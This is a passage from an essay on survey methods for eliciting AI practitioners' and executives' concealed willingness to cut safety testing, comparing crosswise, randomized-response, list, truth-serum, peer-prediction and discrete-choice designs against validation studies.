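About a quarter of people have a mother born in those months. A practitioner who would accept the shorter test therefore has a 75 percent chance of choosing "exactly one", compared with 25 percent for a practitioner who would refuse it. These are the same probabilities as for a "yes" with Warner's spinner, so the estimator, the standard error and the privacy calculation are the same. If 40 percent choose "exactly one", the estimated share who would accept the shorter test is again 30 percent, and a practitioner who chose "exactly one" has a 56 percent chance of being willing to accept it.

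The crosswise model feels different to answer because respondents never have to say yes to anything embarrassing or make a false statement. It also works in a postal or online survey without any equipment. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (2020) adds that, unlike a list experiment, it has no ceiling or floor effects. Respondents who choose at random can still produce false positives.

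Supporters of the crosswise model also argue that it has no obviously safe answer. Höglinger, Jann and Diekmann (2016), in *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys*, contrast it with the unrelated-question design, where people can protect themselves by always saying no. Most respondents probably won't see a safe answer in the crosswise model, but an AI engineer might. Answering "both or neither" lowers the estimated chance that she is willing from 30 to 12.5 percent, so it is the safer answer for anyone who wants to look cautious. No choice of months can prevent this, because an answer equally likely from willing and unwilling people would carry no information.

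The choice of birthday matters more for employees than for the general public. Surveys often use the respondent's own, as in "I was born in November or December" from *More than random responding*. But an employer has its employees' dates of birth on file, so a manager who obtained the answers with names attached could look up whether the birthday statement was true and work out the answer to the sensitive one. The birthday of an employee's mother is safer because the manager is much less likely to know it. Researchers should also use a different harmless fact for each sensitive statement. If they used the same statement about the mother's birthday throughout, anyone who knew an employee's true view on one subject could deduce whether the birthday statement was true and then decode all her other answers.

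### Devices, hosts and distrust

Surveys of technical staff usually rely on promises to protect respondents' privacy. For example, *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026), a survey of 185 people in the EU who work on machine-learning products, told participants that it would not collect information that could identify them. With randomized response, respondents can check the protection for themselves, because the calculations above need only school algebra. The protection holds even if the researchers attach a name to every answer, so they could verify where a respondent works without learning her opinion.

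But respondents who understand the method may still not trust it. Coutts and Jann tested several devices on members of a German online panel in 2007. Among people who used an electronic coin on the survey page, 93 percent said they completely understood the instructions, but only 15 percent believed that the technique guaranteed their anonymity. With a real coin, 21 percent believed it, though that difference could be due to chance. With a list experiment, 29 percent did. De Schrijver's respondents, most of them highly educated, also understood the rules well. She describes their trust as low, although their average agreement with "I am confident that my answers are secret" was 4.8 on a six-point scale. One respondent suspected that the survey had saved his IP address, and another would have preferred real dice.

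Engineers have good reason for the same suspicions. Whoever runs the survey can record where a virtual spinner stops. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Spinner-based Randomized-Response Differential Privacy Communication*, Ko, Viswanathan and colleagues (2023) recorded the spins to check whether people in a made-up scenario had followed the instructions. In a real survey, such a record would remove the protection, because the researchers would know which answers were honest. An engineer could read the code that runs in her browser, but not the code on the host's server. Her employer may also be able to monitor what she does on a work laptop.

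Ko and colleagues suggest that respondents toss a real coin instead. Coutts and Jann also had people use the serial numbers of their own banknotes. A survey host can't record the outcome of either method, but both take effort. Median time on the six sensitive questions was 97 seconds with the electronic coin and 169 seconds with banknotes, and the share of people who answered none of the questions rose from 0.5 to 8.8 percent. A crosswise question about a relative's birthday may be the better compromise for busy engineers, because they don't need a coin or have to trust anyone's code.

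## Tests of list experiments and randomized response against known answers

Both methods can give accurate estimates if respondents follow the instructions and are honest once they feel protected. To check whether they do, researchers need a sensitive subject on which they already know the truth. Nobody knows how many AI practitioners would really accept a shorter safety test, so researchers have tested the methods on other secrets, such as votes and cheating at dice.

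### A referendum in Mississippi

In November 2011, Mississippi held a referendum on a constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. In a poll the day before, 44 percent of likely voters said they would vote against the amendment, but 57.6 percent of voters did. Many people had probably hidden their opposition, because the poll had no similar error for the rest of the ballot.

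In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro compared survey methods against the official result. They phoned people who, according to state records, had voted in 19 counties where opposition had been unexpectedly strong. In those counties, 65.3 percent had voted no.

When the team asked 2,655 people directly, 45 percent said they had voted yes and 30 percent said they had voted no. Most of the others refused to answer or said they did not know. Among those who reported a yes or no vote, 40 percent said no, about 25 points below the actual share. A list experiment with 1,352 people did little better, with simple subtraction giving an estimate of 43.8 percent for the no vote and a confidence interval from 31 to 57 percent.

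Randomized response came much closer. The team asked 943 people to toss a coin and say "yes" if it landed on heads or if they had voted yes. Of those who answered, 68.5 percent said "yes". Heads should account for 50 points of that, so the estimated yes vote is (0.685 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 37 percent. The estimated no vote is therefore 63 percent, 2 points below the official result.

Some of this accuracy may have been luck. In a practice round, respondents had to say "yes" if a separate coin toss landed on heads or if they had voted at all. Everyone in the sample had voted, yet about 8 percent said "no". If people made this mistake as often on the real question, correcting for it would reduce the estimated no vote from 63 percent to about 50. Rosenfeld and colleagues doubt that such mistakes inflated the estimate, because counties with more of them in the practice round did not have higher estimates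 of the no vote. Also, 65 percent of those willing to reveal their practice toss reported heads, so some had probably never tossed a coin. After allowing for such people, the team estimated a no vote of 55 percent, which is still much closer to the true result than the direct question's 40.

The list experiment failed Blair and Imai's test for design effects, which may partly explain its poor result. Only 5.3 percent of the voters selected took part in the survey, and they may have differed from other voters. But the team randomly assigned each respondent's methods, so low participation cannot easily explain why randomized response and the direct question gave such different answers.

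### People with a known secret

Comparing an estimate with an official total shows whether the estimate is right overall, but not who answered truthfully. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004) includes six studies in which the researchers knew that every respondent had the sensitive trait, so a perfect method would have produced an estimate of 100 percent.

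On average, randomized response missed 38 percent of the people with the trait, face-to-face interviews 42 percent, telephone interviews 46 percent, paper questionnaires 47 percent and computer questionnaires 62 percent. The telephone and questionnaire figures each come from a single group of respondents, and in two of the six studies face-to-face interviews did better than randomized response.

The meta-analysis also covered 32 studies that compared randomized response with other methods when the true answers were unknown. Randomized response gave the result that seemed more honest on 168 of 226 questions, and its advantage tended to be larger for more sensitive subjects. These comparisons assume that a higher estimate of an embarrassing trait is a better one.

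Under that assumption, a method can look better because it confuses people. Suppose everyone in a sample has committed fraud and 40 percent admit it when asked directly. If the same people ignored the instructions of a crosswise question and picked answers at random, the estimate would be 50 percent, and the crosswise model would appear to have made them more honest. Studies in which everyone has the trait can't reveal this problem, because they include no innocent people who could be wrongly counted as guilty.

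### Dice games and false admissions

Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, tested cheaters and honest people together. They recruited 6,505 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and offered them a $2 bonus for winning at virtual dice. In one game, players privately predicted a roll and reported whether they had been right. The researchers could not identify individual cheaters, but only a sixth of players should have won, and the extra wins implied that about 25 percent had cheated. In the other game, players had to roll a six to win, and the survey recorded their rolls, which showed that about 5 percent had cheated.

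Some players were then asked directly whether they had reported their result honestly, and others were asked through a forced-response, unrelated-question or crosswise design. In the prediction game, only 10 percent of cheaters admitted cheating when asked directly, and neither the forced-response nor the unrelated-question design clearly improved on this. The crosswise model raised the figure to almost 30 percent, but it also counted about 11 percent of honest players as cheaters.

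Among 1,000 players, 250 of whom had cheated, those rates produce about 70 true admissions and 80 false ones. The resulting crosswise estimate of 15 percent is closer to the true 25 percent than the direct estimate of less than 5 percent, but more than half of the admissions behind it are false. In the game with few cheats, the crosswise estimate was about 8 points too high, while the direct estimate was roughly right.

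Random answering could explain the false admissions. People who choose a crosswise answer at random affect the estimate as if half of them had the trait, so random answers from 22 percent of honest players would produce a false positive rate of 11 percent. Höglinger and Jann suspect confusion rather than carelessness, because honest players did not make false admissions when asked directly.

Secrecy can also make lying easier. When players could see that the survey might have recorded their roll, about 70 percent of cheats confessed when asked directly. A smaller share confessed under each indirect method, although chance could explain these differences. Something similar could happen if a survey asked AI employees about matters on record, such as whether their team had skipped a required test. Employees who would hesitate to tell a lie that others could check might tell it if a coin or a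 birthday made checking impossible.

Later research has not settled how well the crosswise model works. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2021), in *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior*, found that it generally produced higher estimates than direct questions. But 39 of the studies they reviewed assumed that higher estimates were more accurate, and only eight examined whether people had followed the instructions.

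Hoffmann, Meisters and Musch (2021), in *Nothing but the truth?*, asked 1,946 students about a sensitive road traffic behaviour and told some of them to make a good impression. This instruction badly distorted the direct answers but did not change the crosswise model's estimate, which is encouraging for surveys of employees who want to look responsible. However, the instruction would not affect people who answer at random either, so the experiment does not rule out random answering. *More than random responding* (2022) reported evidence that the crosswise model's higher estimates do not come from random answers alone.

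Researchers can also measure random answering and correct for it. Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues propose adding a crosswise question whose two answers are already known, and they applied the method to four surveys of elite athletes about doping. For practitioners whose employer is known, the two statements could be "I work for a company that develops AI" and "A year has thirteen months". Exactly one is true, so anyone who chooses "both or neither" is wrong. If 11 percent do so, about 22 percent are probably answering at random. If the main question then gives an estimate of 22.7 percent, subtracting 11 points for the random answers and dividing by the 78 percent who answered properly gives a corrected estimate of 15 percent.

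### When randomized response reduces admissions

Forced-response designs can err in the opposite direction. In most of the nine experiments by John and colleagues, randomized response gave lower estimates than direct questions, and some estimates were negative. This happens when people refuse to say "yes" when the coin requires it. If half of the respondents must say "yes" because of the coin flip, but only 45 percent of all respondents do, the estimated share with the trait is (0.45 − 0.5) / 0.5, or −10 percent.

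The problem disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable, or when the researchers presented it as desirable. The error could therefore differ between AI companies. When the coin flip requires a "yes" to a question about shortening a safety test, engineers at a company that prides itself on caution might refuse more often than engineers at one that prides itself on speed. A comparison would then exaggerate the difference between the companies in willingness to cut testing. John and colleagues reduced the problem with a modified design that made people less worried about being misunderstood.

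### How large the bias usually is

Blair and colleagues collected 264 list experiments, conducted up to the end of 2017, for which they could also find a direct-question result. They treated the direct estimate minus the list estimate as the bias, so a positive figure means that more people reported the attitude or behaviour when asked directly. The table includes corrections from a later note, *Errata*.

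| Subject | Average bias | Likely range in a new setting | List experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | +14 points | −14 to +42 | 21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | −8 points | −31 to +16 | 13 |
| Selling one's vote | −8 points | −25 to +8 | 19 |
| Voting in an election | +7 points | −12 to +26 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | +4 points | −5 to +13 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | −1 point | −12 to +9 | 12 |

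The average bias was largest where a government could punish people for their answers. It was close to zero for questions about prejudice, where people mainly risk embarrassment. If AI practitioners behave similarly, direct questions should work fairly well for academics in an anonymous survey, and less well for company employees who fear for their jobs. But the ranges are so wide that the averages are a poor guide to any one company.

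The figures also depend on the list experiments being right. In Mississippi, the difference between the direct and list estimates would have put the bias at about 4 points, when it was really about 25. Of the 166 list experiments that Blair and colleagues could test for design effects, 160 passed, but researchers may have left failed lists unpublished. The team cautiously concludes that average biases of 10 or 15 points are unlikely on most subjects. That doesn't rule out smaller biases that would still matter.

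"When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias" recommends that researchers consider the audience respondents have in mind, its power over them and its likely preferences before choosing a method. It recommends a list experiment only with a large sample or where a large bias seems likely. A typical list estimate has about 14 times the variance of a direct one, so a list experiment needs 28,000 respondents to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. With 1,000 respondents, the direct question has the smaller typical error unless its bias exceeds 5.6 points, and with 2,000 the threshold is 3.9 points. By this standard, 98 of the 264 list experiments the paper reviewed were too small to improve on a direct question.

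Blair and colleagues also suggest ways to reduce bias without adding noise, such as letting people complete a survey without an interviewer or put their answers in a ballot box. These work best when respondents worry about the interviewer or someone else in the room. They help less when an AI employee worries that her company will obtain the data. In that case, the stronger protection of an indirect method may be worth some loss of precision.

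### How many practitioners would have to answer

Suppose researchers want to detect a bias of 10 percentage points in a direct question about shorter safety tests. They usually aim for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result if the bias is that large. This requires a standard error of at most 10 / 2.8, or about 3.6 points. The table applies that limit to the designs from the earlier examples, treating the direct question's result as exact and assuming that 15 percent of those invited respond, as in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues.

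| Design | Respondents needed | Invitations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple list experiment | 3,500 | 23,000 |
| List with negatively correlated statements | 2,000 | 13,000 |
| Double list experiment | 1,700 | 12,000 |
| Crosswise model with *p* = 0.75 | 750 | 5,000 |

The estimate from the direct question also has sampling error, which increases the required sample sizes. If a separate group of 500 people answered the direct question and 15 percent said they would accept the shorter test, the simple list would need about 4,300 respondents and the crosswise model about 940.

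Researchers could manage with fewer respondents by asking everyone directly and using the list only for people who deny the trait. Blair and colleagues report that this design has reduced the variance by 12 to 50 percent. But Rosenfeld and colleagues found in a pretest that people were less willing to answer indirect questions about politics after a direct one. An engineer who has just denied that she would shorten a safety test may well suspect a trap when she sees the same statement in a list.

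These sample sizes are hard to reach in such a small population. Karl Koch estimates that "a few thousand" people could notice the most serious problems at frontier AI companies. If there are 3,000, a simple list experiment would need more respondents than exist, and the crosswise model would need a quarter of them to answer. A response rate of 15 percent would produce only 450 answers, enough for the crosswise model to reliably detect a bias of about 13 points and for a simple list experiment to reliably detect one of about 28.

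A survey of all technical staff could reach more people, but it would still give imprecise results for individual companies. In a company with 2,000 technical employees, a 15 percent response rate would give 300 answers, enough for the crosswise model to detect a bias of about 16 points. Response rates could also be much lower. The analysis by O'Donovan and colleagues covered only 4.3 percent of the researchers they invited, and at that rate the crosswise model would need more than 17,000 invitations.

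A smaller sample may be enough if the aim is only to estimate how many people would accept the shorter test. With 450 respondents, the crosswise model would have a smaller typical error than a direct question if the direct question's bias exceeded about 4 points. The simple list would have a smaller typical error than the direct question only if that bias exceeded about 10 points.

The crosswise model's advantage depends on people following the instructions, though. Suppose 15 percent of practitioners would accept the shorter test and all of them say so when asked directly. If 22 percent of practitioners answered the crosswise question at random, the crosswise estimate would be about 23 percent. Researchers might take the 8-point gap as evidence that practitioners were hiding their willingness to cut testing. A larger sample would make them more confident in this mistake, so any crosswise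 survey of practitioners should include a control question with known answers.

Nobody appears to have published a survey that uses either method to study AI practitioners' views on safety, speed or regulation. The closest work, *Hidden Topics*, found signs of approval for mass surveillance in language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

### Why neither method works for executives

With only sixty or so executives who control release dates, chance could decide the result of either method, even if all of them took part. Suppose 18 of the sixty (30 percent) would accept a shorter test, and all sixty answer a crosswise question honestly. On average, 24 would choose "exactly one statement is true", which gives the correct estimate of 30 percent. But the actual number depends on when their mothers were born. If 20 choose that answer, the estimate falls to 17 percent, and if 28 do, it rises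 to 43 percent. About three surveys in ten would have errors at least this large.

At a 15 percent response rate, nine of the sixty executives would answer, and changing one answer would move the estimate by 22 points. Even if all sixty answered, a simple list experiment could reliably detect a bias only if it were about 76 points or more.

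## Asking practitioners to predict their colleagues' answers

Sixty executives are too few for methods that use coin flips or birthdays to hide individual answers, but thousands of their employees have opinions about what they would do. Researchers could ask employees what share of their company's executives, or of their own colleagues, would accept a shorter safety test to release before a rival. An engineer who answers "60 percent" admits nothing about herself, so she has less reason to distort her answer. The method also adds no random noise to the answers. If employees' guesses have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 100 guesses has a standard error of 2 points. However, employees may share a mistaken belief, and asking more of them would not correct it.

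### Two ways to misjudge colleagues

People's guesses about others depend on their own views. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) describes a 1977 experiment in which Ross, Greene and House asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign. Willing students gave higher estimates of how many others would be willing than unwilling students did. Psychologists call this the false-consensus effect, although it need not be a mistake. A student who knows nothing else about the others can reasonably treat her own answer as a sample of one. Researchers disagree about whether people give that sample too much weight.

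Because of this effect, a guess about colleagues reveals a little about the person guessing, and nonresponse bias also affects the guesses. If safety-minded employees are more likely to answer a survey, the survey will probably overestimate how many of their colleagues share their concern.

The opposite error can occur when people hide their views from one another. Suppose eight of the ten engineers on a team think a test was too short, but each stays quiet in the meeting and takes the others' silence for approval. Each may then guess that hardly anyone agrees with her. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers learn about their field from colleagues at their own institution, conferences and social media, where they mostly hear from people like themselves and from prominent people.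 Employees of frontier AI companies may know even less about one another's opinions, because secrecy limits what they can discuss.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec, a professor at MIT, used the link between people's own answers and their predictions to create an incentive for honesty. In his Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, respondents answer a multiple-choice question and predict what percentage of people will choose each answer. The researchers then give each answer an information score:

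information score = ln(*a* / *g*)

Here *a* is the share of respondents who gave the answer, and *g* is the geometric mean of respondents' predictions of that share (the *n*th root of the product of *n* predictions). Respondents whose answers score higher earn more money, for themselves or for a charity.

Suppose 30 percent of practitioners say they would accept a shorter safety test, and everyone had predicted 20 percent. "Yes" scores ln(0.30/0.20), or +0.41, while "no" scores ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13, even though it is the more popular answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, so nobody gains just by choosing the majority answer.

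It is less obvious why this should reward honesty. Suppose all practitioners start out thinking that the share who would accept the shorter test is either 20 or 40 percent, with equal probability. By Bayes' rule, someone who would accept it raises the probability of the higher figure to two-thirds and predicts 33 percent on average. Someone who would refuse it lowers that probability to three-sevenths and predicts 29 percent. If everyone else is honest, the scores are as follows:

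| Answer | Score if 40% are willing | Score if 20% are willing | Average score a willing person expects | Average score an unwilling person expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | +0.27 | −0.39 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| "No" | −0.15 | +0.13 | −0.06 | +0.01 |

Both the willing and the unwilling person expect to do better by telling the truth. The willing person knows she is in the minority, but also that unwilling people will predict fewer "yes" answers than she does. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. The full method also rewards accurate predictions, which gives people a reason to make them carefully.

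Prelec proved that honest answers have the highest expected score under certain assumptions. Respondents must expect one another to be honest. They must also start with the same beliefs and revise them by Bayes' rule, so that everyone with the same answer makes the same prediction about the others. The sample must be large enough that no single person noticeably affects the result, although Weaver and Prelec note that honesty has the highest expected score even in very small samples, where scores are less stable. They doubt that real surveys meet all these conditions, and they note that honesty is not the only equilibrium. Employees who expect one another to lie may therefore have no incentive to answer honestly.

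The theorem also applies only to people who want the highest score. An engineer who fears losing her job and equity will not risk them for a small bonus.

To test whether the method works despite these problems, Weaver and Prelec asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. Some participants competed for $25 payments based on their scores, while the others could win the same amount at random and were asked to be honest. The first group claimed to recognise fewer invented items and about as many real ones, even when they earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to know. This is encouraging, but pretending to know an invented term is a minor lie, and the participants' answers could not affect their careers.

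### Psychologists' admissions about their research

The closest precedent in a profession is a survey of American psychologists that Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec published in 2012. They asked about ten questionable research practices, most of which fall short of fraud but make false findings more likely. Like trading safety for speed, these practices can give researchers who cut corners an advantage over those who do not.

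The team emailed 5,964 psychologists at major universities, and 2,155 responded. Respondents reported whether they had ever used each practice, and estimated what percentage of other psychologists had used it and what percentage of those would admit it. Because the survey was anonymous, the team could not pay people for their scores. Instead, they told about half of the respondents that the size of a charity donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, and used Prelec's method to calculate the donation.

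| Practice | Admitted without the truth incentive | Admitted with it |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting everything a study measured | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Only the increases for unexpected findings and early stopping were statistically significant after the team corrected for testing ten practices. The average admission rate for the nine practices other than falsification rose from 33.0 to 36.6 percent. The effect tended to be larger for practices that respondents considered harder to defend. If AI practitioners behave similarly, a truth incentive would matter more for a question about hiding a dangerous test result than for one about shortening a test by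 a few days. The team could not tell how much of the effect came from the donation and how much from the explicit request for honesty.

Psychologists reported more misconduct by others than by themselves. *Questionable research practices among Italian research psychologists* (Agnoli, Wicherts and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Americans without the truth incentive admitted to an average of 29.9 percent of the ten practices, while the average estimate for colleagues was 39.1 percent. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the survey without the incentive among 277 Italian psychologists and found a larger gap, 27.3 versus 47.5 percent. The Italians thought 18.7 percent of their colleagues had falsified data, but only 2.3 percent admitted doing so.

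Both teams also tried to correct for lying by dividing the share of respondents who admitted a practice by the share of its users whom respondents expected to admit it. If 30 percent admit a practice and respondents think half of those who used it would admit it, the corrected figure is 60 percent. For some practices the corrected figure exceeded 100 percent, which is impossible, so respondents had evidently underestimated how willing their colleagues were to admit them. Agnoli and colleagues concluded that guesses about colleagues reveal what people believe about their profession but are not valid measures of what its members do.

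### The dispute over the survey's wording

Fiedler and Schwarz (2015) argue in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited* that several of the original questions were too ambiguous. A careful researcher who runs dozens of extra analyses cannot publish them all, so she has to admit "failing to report all of a study's dependent measures", even if she hid nothing important. Surveys of AI practitioners could easily repeat this mistake. If researchers asked whether a manager had ever released a model before testing was complete, one who had left a single trivial test unfinished would have to say yes.

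Fiedler and Schwarz also object to inferring how common a practice is from the share of people who have ever used it. In their own survey of 1,138 German psychologists, which used more precise wording, 47 percent admitted having claimed at least once to have predicted an unexpected result. But after accounting for how often respondents did so, they estimated that the practice affected only 10 percent of published findings.

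The guesses about colleagues were less accurate. Fiedler and Schwarz asked 35 graduate students in the Netherlands to estimate how often psychologists used each practice across all their hypothesis tests. This figure should be far lower than the share of psychologists who had ever used the practice, but the students' estimates were close to the original survey's results. The students may have judged by how familiar each practice sounded.

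Agnoli and colleagues defended the American admission rates by pointing out that Fiedler and Schwarz had compared the German admissions with American averages that included the guesses about colleagues. When they compared admissions alone, the rates were similar, at 29.9 percent in the United States, 27.3 percent in Italy and 25.5 percent in Germany. But they agreed with Fiedler and Schwarz that the guesses were unreliable, and some of their own respondents had complained that such guesses were arbitrary.

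Asking people what they have seen colleagues do avoids some of this guesswork but can count the same incident several times. *Negativland* cites a review by Fanelli in which about 2 percent of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data or results, while in surveys about colleagues' behaviour, about 14 percent reported falsification. This gap could arise even if everyone were honest. If two of 100 scientists falsify data and seven different colleagues know about each of them, 14 people will report a case. Similarly, hundreds of employees might report the same rushed release.

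Researchers can reduce this problem by asking for counts, such as how many colleagues an engineer knows well and how many of them have told her they would accept a delay for safety. *How Many Psychologists Use Questionable Research Practices?* used a related method based on respondents' social networks, which produced estimates of up to 24.4 percent of psychologists using such practices in the previous 12 months. Counts would still miss colleagues who keep their views to themselves.

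### AI researchers' predictions about one another

At least two surveys have compared AI researchers' views with their colleagues' predictions of those views, though neither gave respondents an incentive to answer truthfully. In May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They analysed 327 responses, from about 5 percent of the field's active authors. Nearly three quarters of the respondents were academics. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, then estimated the share of researchers who would agree with each by choosing one of five ranges, such as 20–40 percent.

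Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field. They also underestimated support for using insights from other disciplines. Views on scaling may have changed since 2022, but the result shows that researchers can badly misjudge their colleagues' opinions, even on a subject they discuss constantly.

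Some of the apparent error could come from who responded. People in the United States made up 58 percent of Michael and colleagues' respondents but 35 percent of the members of the field's main professional association. A correct prediction about the whole field could therefore look wrong when compared with this sample.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a survey of about 125 alignment researchers by the company AE Studio. The team recruited almost all of them through a post on LessWrong. Respondents included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18 percent helped to lead an alignment organisation. They rated statements beginning "I think" and later rated how well the same statements described what the alignment community believed.

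Respondents generally disagreed that safety work and work on AI capabilities were "mutually exclusive goals", but the researchers had predicted that their community would consider them incompatible. The researchers also wrongly predicted that most of their colleagues expected AGI within five years. They accurately predicted which research directions their colleagues found promising, perhaps because people can see what their colleagues choose to work on.

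Despite the result about safety and capabilities, more than 60 percent of these researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. A researcher can believe without contradiction that safety work benefits from more capable models and that everyone should build them more slowly. Berg and colleagues suggest another explanation, that respondents thought capabilities were advancing so fast that alignment research would hardly speed them up.

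The company also surveyed about 250 people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that only about 25 percent agreed that causes concerned with the long-term future should be the movement's main focus, although respondents had predicted that more than 40 percent would. Their predictions about which causes the movement favoured were closer to its major funders' priorities than to its members' views. Employees of an AI company could make a similar mistake by inferring their colleagues' opinions from what the chief executive praises and rewards.

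### Mistaken beliefs or dishonest answers

When practitioners predict more willingness among their colleagues than they report themselves, they may be hiding their own willingness or overestimating their colleagues'. Suppose 15 percent of a company's engineers say they would accept a shorter safety test, but on average they estimate that 35 percent of their colleagues would. If the estimate is right, 20 percent of the engineers are hiding their willingness. But the engineers may all be honest and overestimate their colleagues' willingness because a few outspoken managers favour speed. A crosswise question with a large enough sample could help distinguish these explanations. A result near 35 percent would suggest concealment, and one near 15 percent would suggest that the engineers are wrong about their colleagues.

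Respondents may be hiding their views even when there is no gap. If 35 percent would accept the shorter test but everyone knows that only 15 percent will admit it, an accurate prediction of the survey's result is 15 percent. The truth serum requires this kind of prediction, so researchers who want to learn about concealment should also ask what share of colleagues would really accept the shorter test. The difference between the two predictions would show how embarrassing or risky respondents think it is to admit being willing to accept it.

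Mistaken beliefs about colleagues matter even when everyone answers honestly. An engineer who wrongly thinks that nobody else wants more testing may decide not to ask for it. Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, cite Bakker and colleagues' argument that researchers who believe questionable practices are widespread are less likely to think they are doing anything wrong. Fiedler and Schwarz warn that publishing inflated estimates can weaken the norm against such practices for the same reason. A headline that most AI engineers expect their colleagues to cut testing could therefore make cutting it seem more acceptable. If the engineers' own answers showed much less willingness, publishing both figures together would help correct the mistake. An open letter in which many employees state their private views at once could also help.

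## Choice experiments that put a price on safety

Choice experiments can estimate how much extra danger engineers would tolerate in exchange for a shorter safety test. Respondents choose between options that differ in several features at once, and researchers work out from many such choices how much of one feature people would give up for another. This is more precise than asking engineers whether they or most of their colleagues would accept a shorter test, because the options specify how much shorter the test would be and how much danger that would add. Market researchers usually call the method conjoint analysis, and economists call a closely related one a discrete choice experiment. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) lists uses ranging from estimating what customers would pay for a product to finding out which treatments clinicians prefer. The work with clinicians is a useful precedent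 because they, like AI executives, make such choices at work while other people bear much of the risk.

No published choice experiment appears to have asked AI practitioners about safety and speed. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used one to compare ethical principles for AI, but its respondents were users. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) asked 1,789 American adults to choose between values for AI, including safety.

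### Two release plans

A survey of employees at frontier AI companies could ask which of these plans they would choose for their own company's next model:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before release | 2 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Planned safety tests completed | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that the model causes a serious incident | 3% | 1% |
| Closest rival | Also waits | Also waits |
| Regulation | No review required | No review required |

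Each respondent might see ten such pairs. The survey software randomly draws the delay, the test coverage and the risk for each plan. It draws the rival's behaviour and the regulation once for each pair, since a company cannot change either by picking a plan.

The random draws matter because long delays, thorough tests and low risk usually go together in real releases, so nobody can tell from a company's decisions which of them its managers care about. But random draws also produce some odd plans. An engineer who reads that a company has finished 95 percent of its tests and still faces a 5 percent risk may not believe the risk figure, and may judge the danger by the share of tests finished instead.

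### From choices to an exchange rate

Discrete choice experiments rest on random utility theory. It assumes that each option has some value to the person choosing, called its utility, and that people pick the option with the highest utility. Researchers see only the choices, so they treat whatever they cannot observe as random. Suppose they fit a standard model, the logit, to practitioners' choices and get this result:

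utility = −0.04 × weeks of delay − 0.20 × percentage points of risk

chance of choosing B = 1 / (1 + e^−(utility of B − utility of A))

The full model would also include terms for test coverage, the rival and regulation, but these are the same for both plans in the table and cancel out. Plan A's utility is −0.08 − 0.60 = −0.68, and plan B's is −0.48 − 0.20 = −0.68, so respondents should split evenly. If plan B's delay were 8 weeks, its utility would rise to −0.52 and about 54 percent would choose it.

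Dividing 0.20 by 0.04 gives the exchange rate. Respondents accept five weeks of delay for each percentage point of risk removed, so ten weeks exactly offset two points in the table.

The method can work with few people because each person makes several choices and no coins or harmless statements add noise. Suppose all sixty or so executives who control release dates each picked one option from each of ten pairs, with delays of 0 to 20 weeks and risks of 1 to 5 percent. If they all had the same preferences, the exchange rate would have a standard error of about 1.5 weeks. If only nine responded, the standard error would be about 4 weeks.

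Practitioners probably don't all have the same preferences. An average accepted delay of five weeks could come from a group in which half would accept ten weeks and half would accept none, and a company led by someone from the second half would not wait at all. Researchers can let the coefficients vary from person to person, but they need more data to do it well.

Respondents also answer some questions almost at random. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues repeated eight prominent conjoint studies and found that much of the variation in answers was effectively noise. Random answers would distort an exchange rate less than other results, because the rate is a ratio of two coefficients. If practitioners chose at random in a fifth of the pairs, both coefficients would shrink by about a fifth and their ratio would hardly change.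 But a habit such as reading only the line about delay would distort the ratio badly.

Showing people the same pair twice helps reveal such problems. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma* did this with the order of the options reversed, and respondents made the same choice both times for about 79 percent of pairs. They took 9 seconds longer on pairs where they contradicted themselves, which suggests they found the options nearly equal and were not just clicking through.

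### Waiting alone and waiting together

To separate willingness for a unilateral slowdown from willingness for a coordinated one, researchers let the cost of delay depend on the rival:

utility = −0.04 × weeks − 0.06 × weeks × *R* − 0.20 × risk

*R* is 0 if the rival also waits and 1 if it releases on schedule. When the rival releases on schedule, each week of delay lowers utility by 0.10, so respondents accept only two weeks of delay to reduce risk by one point, instead of five. The three-week difference measures how much their willingness to wait depends on whether the rival waits. An executive with the payoffs of the two-company game would show a large difference, while someone who opposes any slowdown would accept few weeks per point in both cases.

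The regulation line can distinguish legally required coordination from voluntary coordination. Practitioners might accept a five-week delay if a law makes everyone wait, but only three weeks if the rival has promised to wait, because they doubt the promise.

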